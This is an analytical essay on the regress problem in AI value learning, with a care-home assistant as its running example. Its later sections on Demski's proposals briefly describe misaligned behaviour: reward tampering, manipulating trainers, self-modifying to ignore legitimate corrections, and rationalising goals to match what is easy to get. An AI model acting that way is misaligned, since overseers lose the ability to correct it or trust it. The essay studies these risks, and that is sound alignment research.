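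4. But for every option, and at every order, a reasonable agent gives some probability to a norm that forbids it.
5. So if all norms are internal, a reasonable agent may never choose anything.
6. A reasonable agent can at least sometimes choose rationally.
7. Therefore at least one norm is external.

The premises are steps 1, 2, 4 and 6. Tarsney regards steps 1 and 6 as hard to deny, so the dispute is about steps 2 and 4. Step 2 rests on a claim Tarsney quotes from the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, that "we cannot guide our behavior by norms about which we are uncertain". Tarsney supports step 4 by pointing out that we have less to go on in judging moral principles than in physics, where we already can't be certain. A weaker version of step 4 would be enough to raise the problem, since it seems wrong that an agent who merely happens to have doubts at every order should be paralysed by them.

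Bradley (2025) disputes this conclusion and defends internalism, arguing that even if no single internal norm can always guide us, in every situation at least one can. Even if this is true of people, someone would still have to give a machine enough norms to cover every situation.

An assistant that runs Armstrong's formula never gets stuck in the regress, because its program has no step for questioning the formula. The designers have to decide where to stop. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that designers face a similar problem when they disagree about which moral decisions a system should make and which methods would produce them. Robinson finds the existing ways of stopping the regress either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

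### Where to stop

Brian Weatherson would stop the regress at first-order norms. As Tarsney reports his view, the true first-order norms bind everyone, whatever they believe. On this view, if eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for the eater than any other diet, then even someone with compelling arguments that it is a serious wrong ought to eat it.

That sounds reckless, but Weatherson (2014), in *Running risks morally*, denies that moral recklessness is a wrong. He argues that people who tried to avoid it would be motivated by a concern with morality for its own sake, an unattractive motive that philosophers call moral fetishism. He also thinks his opponents end up close to his own position. Tarsney (2019), in a draft of *Metanormative Regress*, quotes him as writing that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist", because any theory must judge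 people who doubt it. A review of his book *Normative Externalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the dilemma he poses for internalists. If they tell people to follow the principles that the evidence actually supports, they have adopted an external standard, and if they don't, they drift into radical subjectivism.

Weatherson may be right about what people ought to do, but designers can't build his answer into a machine. They would have to install the true values, and they turned to value learning because nobody could write those down. Tarsney objects more generally that if the true first-order norm were, for instance, to maximise everybody's pleasure, then on Weatherson's view it would be irrational for a person to favour her family even if she were justifiably certain that she had most reason to do so.

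In *Should you look before you leap* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Sepielli starts from the observation that people manage to act. He is in some sense uncertain about nearly everything, including what the strings on a guitar are, but he can play a chord without thinking. Only conscious uncertainty, which leaves a person without direction, calls for a further rule, and that uncertainty tends to end.

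Sepielli admits that this solves only the psychological problem. If a doctor was unsure whether a medicine was safe for a child, and prescribed it because her doubts vanished after a coffee, the parents would hardly be reassured. Similarly, an assistant with a single rule in its code acts without hesitation, but nobody has made the rule any safer.

He still thinks it is better to take a leap of faith at a higher level. Someone who picks one rule and ignores the others gives no weight to rules they think might be correct. Going up a level and using an unexamined rule to combine them at least takes them all into account. This is a good reason to go up one level, and perhaps two, but the top rule is still unexamined wherever the agent stops.

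Tarsney accepts that some norm must be external and tries to rely on only one, the enkratic principle that people should do what they believe they have most reason to do. Because people are usually unsure what that is, Tarsney uses a version on which they should maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the objective reasons for choosing it, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across the moral views the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. For the assistant, this is Armstrong's formula again. After one refusal of its arm, the assistant puts 60% on "independence first", so the garden walk scores +2.8 and the assistant opens the door. Doubts about the formula make no difference, so the regress stops at the second order.

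But it seems odd that rationality should require someone to maximise expected choiceworthiness even if they have excellent arguments against doing so. Tarsney replies that rationality means fitting one's choices to one's beliefs about what matters, and that being rational isn't one of the things that matter. Beliefs about rationality therefore don't need to guide the choice. He concedes that his principle can't help anyone who is unsure about rationality itself.

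The reply explains why some second-order norm might be external, but it doesn't determine the formula. Tarsney leans towards a different version, which forbids an option only if an alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. Applied to the walk alone, that version permits either choice, because the walk is more likely than the locked door both to score above zero and to score below it. Tarsney expects the two versions to agree closely in normal circumstances, but a designer still has to pick one.

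The 2019 draft also describes how the regress can return. The formula adds +10 on the scale of independence to −8 on the scale of safety, which assumes that a point is worth the same on both. If a point of safety should count double, the walk scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 16 = −0.4, and the door stays locked. The assistant may be unsure of the exchange rate between the scales, and then unsure how to average over possible rates.

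Tarsney tentatively suggests treating each exchange rate as a separate moral view on one shared scale. With 20% on "safety first" at single strength and 20% at double strength, the walk scores 6 − 1.6 − 3.2 = +1.2. This blocks the regress if a shared scale exists, which Tarsney thinks likely but can't prove. It also expands the value prior, because the designers must now choose probabilities for the strength of each set of values as well as for which set is right.

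### When the levels come to agree

The regress would be harmless if all the rules at some level led to the same verdict, because an agent could then act without being certain of any of them. The economist Philip Trammell proved that this happens under certain conditions, and Tarsney calls his argument the most promising of its kind.

Suppose the assistant is split evenly between two rules for combining "safety first" and "independence first". The averaging rule is Armstrong's formula. The cautious rule takes the midpoint between that average and the worst possible score, which is −8 for the walk. With 60% on "independence first", the walk scores +2.8 under the averaging rule and −2.6 under the cautious rule. Keeping the door locked scores 0 under both, so the averaging rule favors the walk and the cautious rule favors keeping the door locked.

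At the second level, the assistant is unsure which of those two scores to use, so it applies the same two rules to them. The averaging rule gives (2.8 − 2.6) / 2 = +0.1. The cautious rule gives the midpoint between +0.1 and −2.6, which is −1.25. The assistant can repeat this indefinitely.

| Level | Walk under the averaging rule | Walk under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.80 | −2.60 |
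| 2 | +0.10 | −1.25 |
| 3 | −0.58 | −0.91 |
| 4 | −0.74 | −0.83 |
| Endless | −0.80 | −0.80 |

From the third level on, both rules score the walk below zero, so the assistant keeps the door locked. It is still evenly split between the rules, but the split no longer affects the decision. The table also shows a difficulty for Sepielli's advice, because an assistant that leapt at the second level, using the averaging rule, would have opened the door.

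Trammell's result has four main conditions. At each level, the agent must give positive probability to only finitely many rules. Every rule must be complete, meaning that it scores all the options, and cardinal, meaning that the scores share a scale with meaningful distances. Every rule must also be compromising, meaning that its score for an option lies strictly between the lowest and highest scores from the level below, unless those are equal.

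Those conditions guarantee agreement only if the hierarchy can continue past all the finite levels. The scores will come together over levels 1, 2, 3 and so on if the same rules also apply at every level with the same probabilities, and small changes in a rule's input scores make only small changes in its output score. The care home example meets these conditions too. Even then, the rules may disagree on a close call at every finite level. If keeping the door locked were worth exactly −0.8, the averaging rule would prefer the walk at every finite level, and the cautious rule would prefer the locked door.

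The requirement to compromise is easy to break. If the cautious rule is replaced with one that scores options only by their worst case, the walk scores −8 under that rule at every level. Even if the assistant gives this rule a probability of just 1%, the averaging rule's score for the walk falls slightly at each level, drops below zero at the thirty-first, and approaches −8. The levels still come to agree, but on the answer given by a rule that the assistant considers almost certainly wrong.

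If we add a rule that looks only at the best case, it gives the walk +10 at every level. The scores then never narrow from the range of −8 to +10, however little probability the assistant gives to the two extreme rules, so the assistant never gets a verdict. Tarsney points out that a well-known proposal, to follow whichever moral theory is most probable, isn't compromising either. It would give the walk the full +10 as soon as "independence first" passed 50%.

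When the conditions do hold, the agreement still depends on what the designers put in. Write a for the averaging rule's score at some level and c for the cautious rule's. At the next level they become (a + c)/2 and (a + 3c)/4, and the quantity a + 2c comes out unchanged. The two scores must therefore meet at (a + 2c)/3. In terms of the average score and the worst score at the bottom, this is

(2 × average + worst) / 3

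For the walk, it gives (5.6 − 8) / 3 = −0.8. The endless hierarchy is equivalent to one fixed rule that puts two-thirds of the weight on the average and one-third on the worst case. If the designers had put 80% on the averaging rule instead of 50%, the fixed rule would have been (5 × average + worst) / 6, the walk would have scored +1.0, and the assistant would have opened the door.

The resident can still influence the decision. If she refuses the assistant's arm a second time, the probability of "independence first" rises to 90%, and the walk then scores +2.8 even with the designers' equal split across the rules. But that split is a prior that her behaviour can't update, because a rule for combining values makes no predictions about what she will do. Trammell's result answers the philosophical worry by showing that an agent doesn't need certainty to act, but it doesn't help designers choose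 the probabilities of the rules.

### Judging one final value against another

Petersen finds a similar regress in the idea of a machine that learns its final values, the things it values for their own sake. Learning differs from random change because a system that learns must correct itself using some measure of error, which compares how things are with how they should be.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to value its queen in chess because keeping the queen usually helped it win, and winning was its standard for what to value. To learn that winning was the wrong goal, it would have needed another standard for judging winning, and that standard would then have been its real final goal.

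Bostrom's preferred design for a value learner, adapted from Dewey's pool of utility functions, has the same structure. It updates the probability that each function satisfies a "value criterion", such as matching the values somebody has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine can revise its estimate of what the envelope contains, but it has no standard for deciding that it should have used a different criterion.

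The same problem would arise in any machine that corrects its own faults. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent must assess its performance against a benchmark, and that it can fail at this assessment too. One proposed solution is to rely on feedback from the environment, though the paper argues that every solution has a drawback. In the care home, feedback can show that the assistant's forecasts of falls were wrong, but not that it was wrong to care so much about falls.

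Petersen answers that a final goal can be vague enough to leave something to learn. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding wealth and starts spreading good cheer. One could say that he learned a new final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and learned what happiness involved. Petersen counts both as learning in the sense that matters. Similarly, the assistant might start with the goal of helping the resident live well and gradually work out what this means for her.

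The agent still needs a way to decide whether a conflict calls for changing the goal or the beliefs. Petersen proposes coherence, which means finding the combination of goals and beliefs with the most mutual support and the least tension. He compares this to seating wedding guests when some get on and others don't. The agent can revise any single belief or goal except the demand for coherence, and Petersen calls maximal coherence its "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal."

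Any consistent set of goals would satisfy a requirement of coherence alone, including a desire for paperclips. Petersen therefore wants to start the machine with many simple goals, such as smiles, laughter, contented sighs and freedom from coercion, in the hope that trying to reconcile them will lead it to the one thing that underlies most of them, human happiness.

To test this, suppose the assistant can interpret "living well" as either a calm, safe life or a life the resident runs herself. Its designers gave it four simple, weighted goals: preventing falls (5), quiet nights (2), granting requests (4) and time outdoors (2). The calm life fits the first two goals and scores 7, while the self-directed life fits the other two and scores 6. If the assistant notices that the resident cheers up in the garden, and this adds 2 to the self-directed life's score, that life becomes the more coherent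 choice by 8 to 7. The assistant does learn from what it notices, but if its designers had given granting requests a weight of 1, the calm life would still have led by 7 to 5.

One of Petersen's examples shows the same sensitivity. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa once had to choose between posts at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines scores for each post on research, comfort and culture. Weights of 5, 3 and 2 favour Harvard by 67 to 61, and weights of 3, 3 and 4 favour Columbia by 69 to 61.

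Coherence under a fixed scoring system like this one amounts to a prior. If there are finitely many possibilities, we can set the probability of each combination of goal and evidence proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score. By Bayes' rule, the most coherent goal given any evidence is then also the most probable. Scores of 7 and 6 become odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the calm life, and the observation in the garden changes them to about 2.7 to 1 against it. The designers' weights determine in advance how every possible observation will change the odds.

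Petersen's scheme could still be better than a short list of candidate values. An assistant that is free to look for whatever explains the resident's refusals, requests and silences might infer that she doesn't want to be a burden, which the designers never thought of. It could do this only if it were able to form that idea. Petersen acknowledges that choosing the starting goals and their weights is difficult, and calls this the recipe problem. Designers can't rely on trial and error to solve it, because with a superintelligent machine they would probably have no chance to correct their first error.

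Coherence can also increase for bad reasons. Petersen describes "thinkful wishing", in which an agent changes what it wants to match what it can easily get. An assistant that has trouble making garden walks safe could remove the tension by concluding that the resident prefers the lounge. Giving extra weight to her own statements would make that conclusion less likely, but someone has to decide how much weight to give them.

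A machine might go further and learn what counts as coherence too. Petersen grants that the concept is vague and needs to be made more precise. But if the machine judges proposed definitions by its current one, the current definition becomes the fixed standard, and a machine that started with a poor definition could judge that definition perfectly coherent.

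## Learning at every level at once

Abram Demski similarly objects that every theory of coherence stipulates what coherence is and then holds that definition fixed. *Learning Normativity* proposes to make every part of the system open to learning. People could correct its plans, its values, how it learns values and how it judges all of these, and a single learner would learn from every correction. No other proposal has gone as far in trying to do without a privileged top level.

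Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, or what people mean by "should". The main example is language. Native speakers often make mistakes, so a child who copied them exactly would copy the mistakes too. Linguists can state many rules of grammar, but the rules have exceptions and nobody knows all of them. Speakers can usually tell whether a sentence sounds right, but they are sometimes wrong. None of these sources defines correct English, yet nearly everyone learns it from them, and some people write better than their teachers. Demski hopes a machine could similarly learn how to behave from evidence that is good but never final.

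### What people should be able to correct

On this view, no feedback is perfectly reliable. If a nurse says on a busy morning that the resident is fine to walk alone, the assistant should be able to treat the remark as limited evidence, perhaps tripling the odds, so that later evidence can outweigh it. It should also be able to reinterpret feedback as it learns more about the people giving it. For example, it might learn that people judge less carefully just before lunch, or that when they call a plan "weird" they sometimes mean unusual and sometimes bad.

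No loss function is perfect either. A loss function scores a learner's mistakes, and training tries to reduce the score. Demski distrusts loss functions, including any used to choose other loss functions, as much as written-down values. The system therefore has to accept corrections at every level.

| What the staff correct | Example |
|---|---|
| A plan | "Don't lock the garden door this afternoon." |
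| The values behind it | "She would rather risk a fall than stay indoors." |
| How to learn her values | "If she refuses an arm before breakfast, she's stiff, not proud." |
| How to judge such lessons | "On her moods, trust the night staff over her file." |

The table could have endless levels, but the staff can't work through them all, so lessons from one level must carry over to others. Demski gives Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as an example of a rule that is a good starting point at nearly every level.

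People also need a way to object to how the system reached an answer. The resident's refusals could have come from pride or fear, and her behaviour could not show which, but a nurse who can see that the assistant treats them as pride can reject that reading directly. Demski gives the example of a system that learns from a reward button. A model in which the reward comes from the button predicts the reward best, but people want the system to learn that the reward stands for something they value. They can discourage the more accurate model only by giving feedback on the model itself.

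This feedback has to reach the whole process. If designers add a supervisor program that collects comments on the assistant's reasoning and adjusts it, nobody can comment on the supervisor's reasoning. A second supervisor that watched the first would have the same defect.

The system must also generalise from such feedback, which an ordinary Bayesian learner does badly. Suppose the assistant has three hypotheses about the resident. Two come from a program that treats every complaint as a symptom of confusion, and each has a probability of 20%. The third has a probability of 60%. If staff reject one of the first two, the assistant rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, and the other hypothesis from that program rises from 20% to 25%. Demski points out that Solomonoff's universal prior behaves like this too. When people reject a program, programs that begin with the same code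 become more probable, so people would have to find and delete every bad one separately.

### A quantilizer made of quantilizers

Demski offered a design as a proof of concept, so that the requirements wouldn't look impossible. Its building block is the quantilizer, a deliberately mild optimiser that picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. It takes three inputs: a value function V that ranks options, a "safe distribution" S that supplies the options and rarely includes a catastrophic one, and a fraction q that sets how selective the quantilizer is.

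For example, the assistant might sample from what experienced carers would do this afternoon, rank the actions by V, and choose at random from the top 10%. Suppose one in 1,000 of the carers' actions would be catastrophic. Even if V is so bad that it ranks all of these in the top 10%, the chance of choosing one is only one in 100. In general, if a fraction c of the safe distribution is catastrophic and the assistant chooses from the top fraction q, the risk is at most c/q.

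Somebody still has to supply V, S and q. In the recursive version, other quantilizers do so.

1. Every candidate is a package (V, S, q, o), where o is an output such as a plan for the afternoon.
2. The designers provide an initial distribution over packages.
3. The system draws three packages at random. A quantilizer takes its value function from one, its safe distribution from another and its fraction from the third, and uses them to select a new package.
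4. Doing this many times gives a new distribution over packages. The system draws from that one in the next round, and so on.
5. It stops when another round would leave the distribution unchanged. Such a distribution is called stationary, and it is a fixed point of the process.
6. The system draws one package from the stationary distribution and carries out its plan.

The packages in each round select those in the next, and the packages in the last round supply plans. Because every level uses the same kind of package, a lesson about what makes a good value function can apply at all of them. At the fixed point, adding another level would change nothing, and in this sense the design compresses an endless hierarchy into one process.

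But there can be many stationary distributions, and some of them are very bad. Suppose, to simplify, that each package is either careful or reckless, and that a new package is careful whenever at least two of the three packages behind it are careful. If x is the share of careful packages in one round, the share in the next is 3x² − 2x³.

| Rounds | Start at 40% careful | Start at 50% | Start at 60% |
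|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 50% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 50% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 50% | 89.9% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% |

The distribution stays the same if it starts all careful, all reckless or evenly split. The rounds themselves don't favour care over recklessness, so the initial distribution determines where the system ends up.

Feedback therefore works by changing the system's beliefs about the initial distribution. Suppose the designers think it equally likely that the right one is 40% careful or 60% careful. After six rounds the system proposes a reckless plan, and the staff mark it as wrong. By then, the 40% start produces reckless packages 99.8% of the time and the 60% start 0.2% of the time. If the system scores each start by its chance of avoiding such a plan, the odds go from even to about 400 to one in favour of the 60% start. Comments on values, or on how to judge values,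 work in a similar way. The system determines which packages a comment counts against, and then which starts produce those packages. This takes a lot of computing, because six rounds use 729 initial packages to produce a single output, and the system has to repeat them many times for every start it considers.

In this learner, the initial distribution is a hyperparameter, and the probabilities the designers assign to its possible values are a hyperprior. The system's response to any series of comments follows from that hyperprior, the quantilizing process and the rule for translating comments into evidence, all of which the designers chose before anyone commented.

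### Where feedback does not reach

Demski judged that the design went most of the way on five of the nine requirements in the essay, and named two serious failures.

The bigger problem is that a fixed rule converts each comment into evidence about packages. Demski writes that this update "is fixed forever", so even if the assistant learned to interpret the resident's remarks very well, that wouldn't change how it interprets the staff's next comment.

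The other failure is that the initial distribution may still act as a top level. Suppose most of the initial packages favor keeping the residents quiet. They could select successors whose plans look kind but contain a small flaw, such as recording some refusals as confusion. After a few rounds, the original packages are gone and all the remaining packages have the flaw, so staff who inspect them can't reject the ones that introduced it.

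People could inspect the initial distribution and reject bad packages there. But nothing above that distribution selected those packages, so the system can't trace the fault to a pattern of selection and correct that too. People would again have to delete bad hypotheses one at a time. The only solution Demski saw was to put probabilities directly on stationary distributions, as if the process had already settled before it began. Any package that was bad at the start would then still be bad at the end, where feedback can catch it. Demski called this "annoyingly non-constructive", because nobody knows how to find the stationary distributions without running the rounds, which might contain malicious code.

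### Starting again after every comment

In a follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski replaced the packages with question-answering systems. Each one can propose a value function, a safe distribution or a solution to the actual problem. People provide the first safe distribution and the first value function, which takes all their feedback literally. The systems selected this way then reinterpret the same feedback with more understanding and choose their successors, and the process repeats. Staff can label whole systems, or single steps in their reasoning, as good or bad.

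Demski wanted to combine two aims that are in tension. People should always be able to correct the system, and the system should be free to conclude that they meant something other than what they said. The literal first round is meant to serve the first aim, and the later rounds the second.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, saw a dilemma in this. If the order of feedback matters, early errors can become permanent, but if it doesn't, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. For example, suppose someone writes "ignore the night staff" on Monday, having left out "don't", and the night staff point out the mistake on Tuesday. An assistant that learns from comments in order will ignore them. One that ignores the order of comments avoids this, but it also can't use what it learned on Monday to understand Tuesday's comment better.

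Demski replied that the system could retrain from the beginning on all the feedback whenever a new comment arrives. The literal first round would then include both notes, and the systems it selected would reread both. The order of arrival would not matter, and the most sophisticated interpreter available would still produce the final reading. Shah asked whether the first few comments would still determine the first generation of systems. Demski answered that all the comments so far would determine it. Shah still didn't follow, and they did not discuss it further.

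Demski seems right about the order in which comments arrive, but the rounds of interpretation also happen in order. The literal reading always comes first, and it needs a rule for handling two notes that contradict each other. If the rule is to follow the more emphatic note, the night staff may still lose out. The designers write that first reading, and the later, more sophisticated readings start from the systems it selects.

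Demski also concedes that retraining after every comment would be intractable. In practice, people would add comments to a system that had already been through several rounds. By then, the system might assign such a high probability to its own interpretation that it would discount the comments as mistakes.

Repetition also weakens the quantilizer's safety guarantee. If one option in 10,000 is catastrophic and each round picks from the top 10%, the risk after one round is at most one in 1,000. If that round's choices then serve as the next round's safe distribution, the limit rises tenfold each round and reaches 100% after the fourth. Later rounds might get better at spotting catastrophes, which could keep the total risk low. For example, if the first round added a risk of 1% and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 2%. A comment on the essay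 suggests requiring such a reduction, but earlier systems would have to estimate the risk, and one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

Another difficulty is that many sets of values are coherent enough to preserve themselves from round to round. Suppose one random system in 10,000 leads towards the values people intended, while one in 1,000 leads towards some other stable set. To find the intended kind, a quantilizer needs q to be as small as one in 10,000. Then c/q is ten, and an upper bound above one on a probability guarantees nothing. Demski ended the essay suspecting that quantilizers were the wrong place to start.

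### Whether people can judge at high levels

Shah also doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels of the hierarchy, because people thinking abstractly often miss things that would be obvious in a particular case. Shah asked why the system should have more than five levels if people had nothing useful to say above the fifth.

Demski answered that the system must be able to accept feedback at any level but doesn't need it at every level. A question-answering system has limited machinery for questions about all the levels, so it will reuse much of it across several. If a nurse corrects how the assistant interprets refusals, the correction also gives it an example of good judgement about interpretation, one level up. Some advice, such as to allow for uncertainty, applies at every level.

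This is convincing for such general advice. How much more specific advice carries over depends on which machinery the levels happen to share, and that is an inductive bias like any other. Demski warns that people's attempts to think at high levels are muddled, so the most natural way to extend them is with more muddle. The system should instead work out what people would say if they could keep more levels in mind. People would have to teach it to do this, and they couldn't check the results at levels they can't judge.

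Shah suggested that it might be enough to have a way of interpreting feedback that works for systems well beyond human ability, provided people can notice when it stops working and fix it. For example, an AI could act freely only in situations on an approved list and follow a safe default elsewhere, while people gradually lengthened the list. Demski replied that even a system slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong values, could do lasting damage, for instance by steering alignment research in a bad direction. Developers might also misjudge how capable the system was.

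Shah's plan relies on outside correction, as the care home already does. That makes it more practical than learning at every level, but it doesn't help with a system that people can no longer correct.

### What the process itself takes for granted

Bunthut, a reader of a companion essay by Demski, raised a more basic problem. Defining a fixed point requires a formal system with assumptions, and a learner inside that system can't revise them. If the learner could revise anything, only physics would constrain where it ended up, so there would be no reason to call the result rational.

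Demski compared the goal to a programmable computer, whose hardware is rigid but has very few built-in assumptions about which programs will run on it. Solomonoff's method has more, because it can't learn to stop using Bayes' rule to choose among hypotheses. Demski is aiming for something between the two.

According to this reply, something stays fixed, but it can be small. That is a reasonable aim, but a bare computer has few built-in assumptions partly because it produces few conclusions. Until someone loads a program, it outputs nothing about residents or garden doors. In the recursive quantilizer, the initial distribution plays the role of the program, and it determined the entire outcome in the example with careful and reckless packages.

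A 2021 review of the agenda reaches a similar conclusion. Jérémy, who wrote it with the approval of colleagues Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, considers several ways to stop the regress. If the levels share a principle such as Occam's razor, something must still give feedback on how the system applies it. If one level accepts feedback about itself, the regress stops, but the outcome depends heavily on the initial prior, and different self-examining processes may reach different conclusions. The starts at 40% and 60% reached different conclusions even though both followed the same rule. As with Trammell's hierarchy of moral rules, the point at which the levels agree depends on what the designers put in.

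Demski shares some of this worry and says that consistency alone isn't enough, and that it should result from something sufficiently like human deliberation. This requirement excludes many bad fixed points, but people who deliberate also reach different answers. Jérémy's objection to the language example is that journalists and novelists follow different norms, and neither group is getting closer to a single ideal English. Two assistants that learned from different homes might therefore disagree without either having made a mistake, which is harmless unless one system has to act for both homes.

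Jérémy doesn't consider any of this fatal, since a research agenda is supposed to list open problems. The review does criticize the essay for not showing that its requirements are critical for safety.

### Source code as a message

Alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a different answer to much the same problem in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020). In his approach, the learner assumes from the start that someone is trying to tell it something.

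*Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* explains this with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She may send only one of three messages.

| Alice's message | Bob's literal reading | Bob's reading if Alice chose it to inform him |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, 1/2 each | Triangle |
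| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, 1/3 each | Square |

With the triangle, Alice does best to say "red", because a literal-minded Bob would then give the triangle a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. With the circle she would say "round", so "red" must mean the triangle. With the square, only the remark about the pipe is true. If Bob repeats the reasoning from his new reading, nothing changes, so he has reached a fixed point. In symbols, with X for the object and "M" for the message,

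P(X | "M") = (1/Z) × P("M" maximises P(X | "M") | X) × P₀(X | "M")

where P₀ is the literal reading and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The unknown P appears on both sides, and more than one P may satisfy the equation. If two messages had no literal meaning, for instance, Alice and Bob could use either one for either of two objects, as long as both knew the code. Wentworth chooses among the solutions by starting from the literal reading and repeating the update.

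In the bold part of the proposal, an AI could treat its own source code as a message from its designers. Suppose the assistant's code sets the prior on "independence first" at 2%, but a note beside the number reads "one resident in five". Before reading either, the assistant considers it equally likely that the designers meant 2% or 20%. Designers who mean 20% make such a typing error one time in 100, while designers who mean 2% write such a note one time in 10,000. The odds are then 100 to one that they meant 20%, so the assistant can use 20% instead. The system in Carey's games, by contrast, could never treat a programmer's error as possible.

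This treats the value prior as evidence, which a stack of priors can't do with its own top level. How much it helps depends on what the assistant thinks the designers meant. If they meant 20% and were wrong about the residents, working out what they meant won't correct the error. But if they meant "whatever share is right", the assistant can also use evidence about the residents to replace the number.

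Wentworth says the idea solves almost none of the core problems. It offers a basin of convergence, a range of starting points close enough to the right one for the AI to correct the remaining errors. The AI still needs a good enough model of how people choose their words and code, and a good enough idea of what "human values" refers to. If everything is open to reinterpretation, the AI also has no fixed assumptions to fall back on when its starting point is too far off.

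Demski liked the proposal because it deals with interpreting feedback, which the first quantilizer design failed to do, but objected that it builds in one model of communication. Demski thought it would be very hard for a system to get beyond that model by rereading its own code. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory to show that a system could do this.

### From quantilizers to markets

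Demski's later essays, collected in *Pointing at Normativity*, discuss a different mechanism, logical induction. It works like a prediction market in which small programs called traders bet on statements. The price of a statement serves as its probability, and traders that bet well grow richer and gain more influence over prices.

Demski thinks a capable learner can't rely on Bayes' rule alone, because evidence such as a nurse's remark rarely makes anything certain. The learner may instead adopt a belief because it trusts the thinking that produced the belief, and it can also revise its standards for which thinking to trust.

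In a 2024 essay, Demski calls for complete feedback, in which the trainer can add any trader to the market. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a trainer provides only rewards. An assistant that cares about the residents and one that cares about the reward signal may expect the same rewards, in which case no reward can distinguish between them. With complete feedback, the trainer can add a trader that bets directly against the bad hypothesis.

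Demski presents this as necessary for safety but not sufficient. The trainer still has to recognise the bad hypotheses, and one that starts with enough money might manipulate the trainer into supporting it. The system also needs an idea of which feedback is legitimate, so that it has no reason to manipulate people. But if that idea is wrong, the system might alter itself to ignore legitimate corrections. Demski leaves open whether a design can prevent both problems. One commenter adds that training for accurate predictions may undo any correction that makes them less accurate.

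In a 2025 essay, still the latest in the sequence as of May 2026, Demski removes the sharp line between predictions and evidence. In an ordinary betting market, a judge settles each bet. Demski treats the judge as another trader, with unlimited money, who buys true statements until their price reaches a dollar. Other sources of evidence can have a smaller effect on prices. A nurse's remark might raise the price of "she is frightened" from 25 cents to 60, and traders with good records could later lower it again.

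This handles fallible feedback more naturally than the quantilizers did, though neither essay gives a full design that meets the original requirements. The market also has its own starting point, since someone has to decide how much money each trader begins with and which traders never run out. Demski says this decision reflects how much the people outside the system trust each trader.
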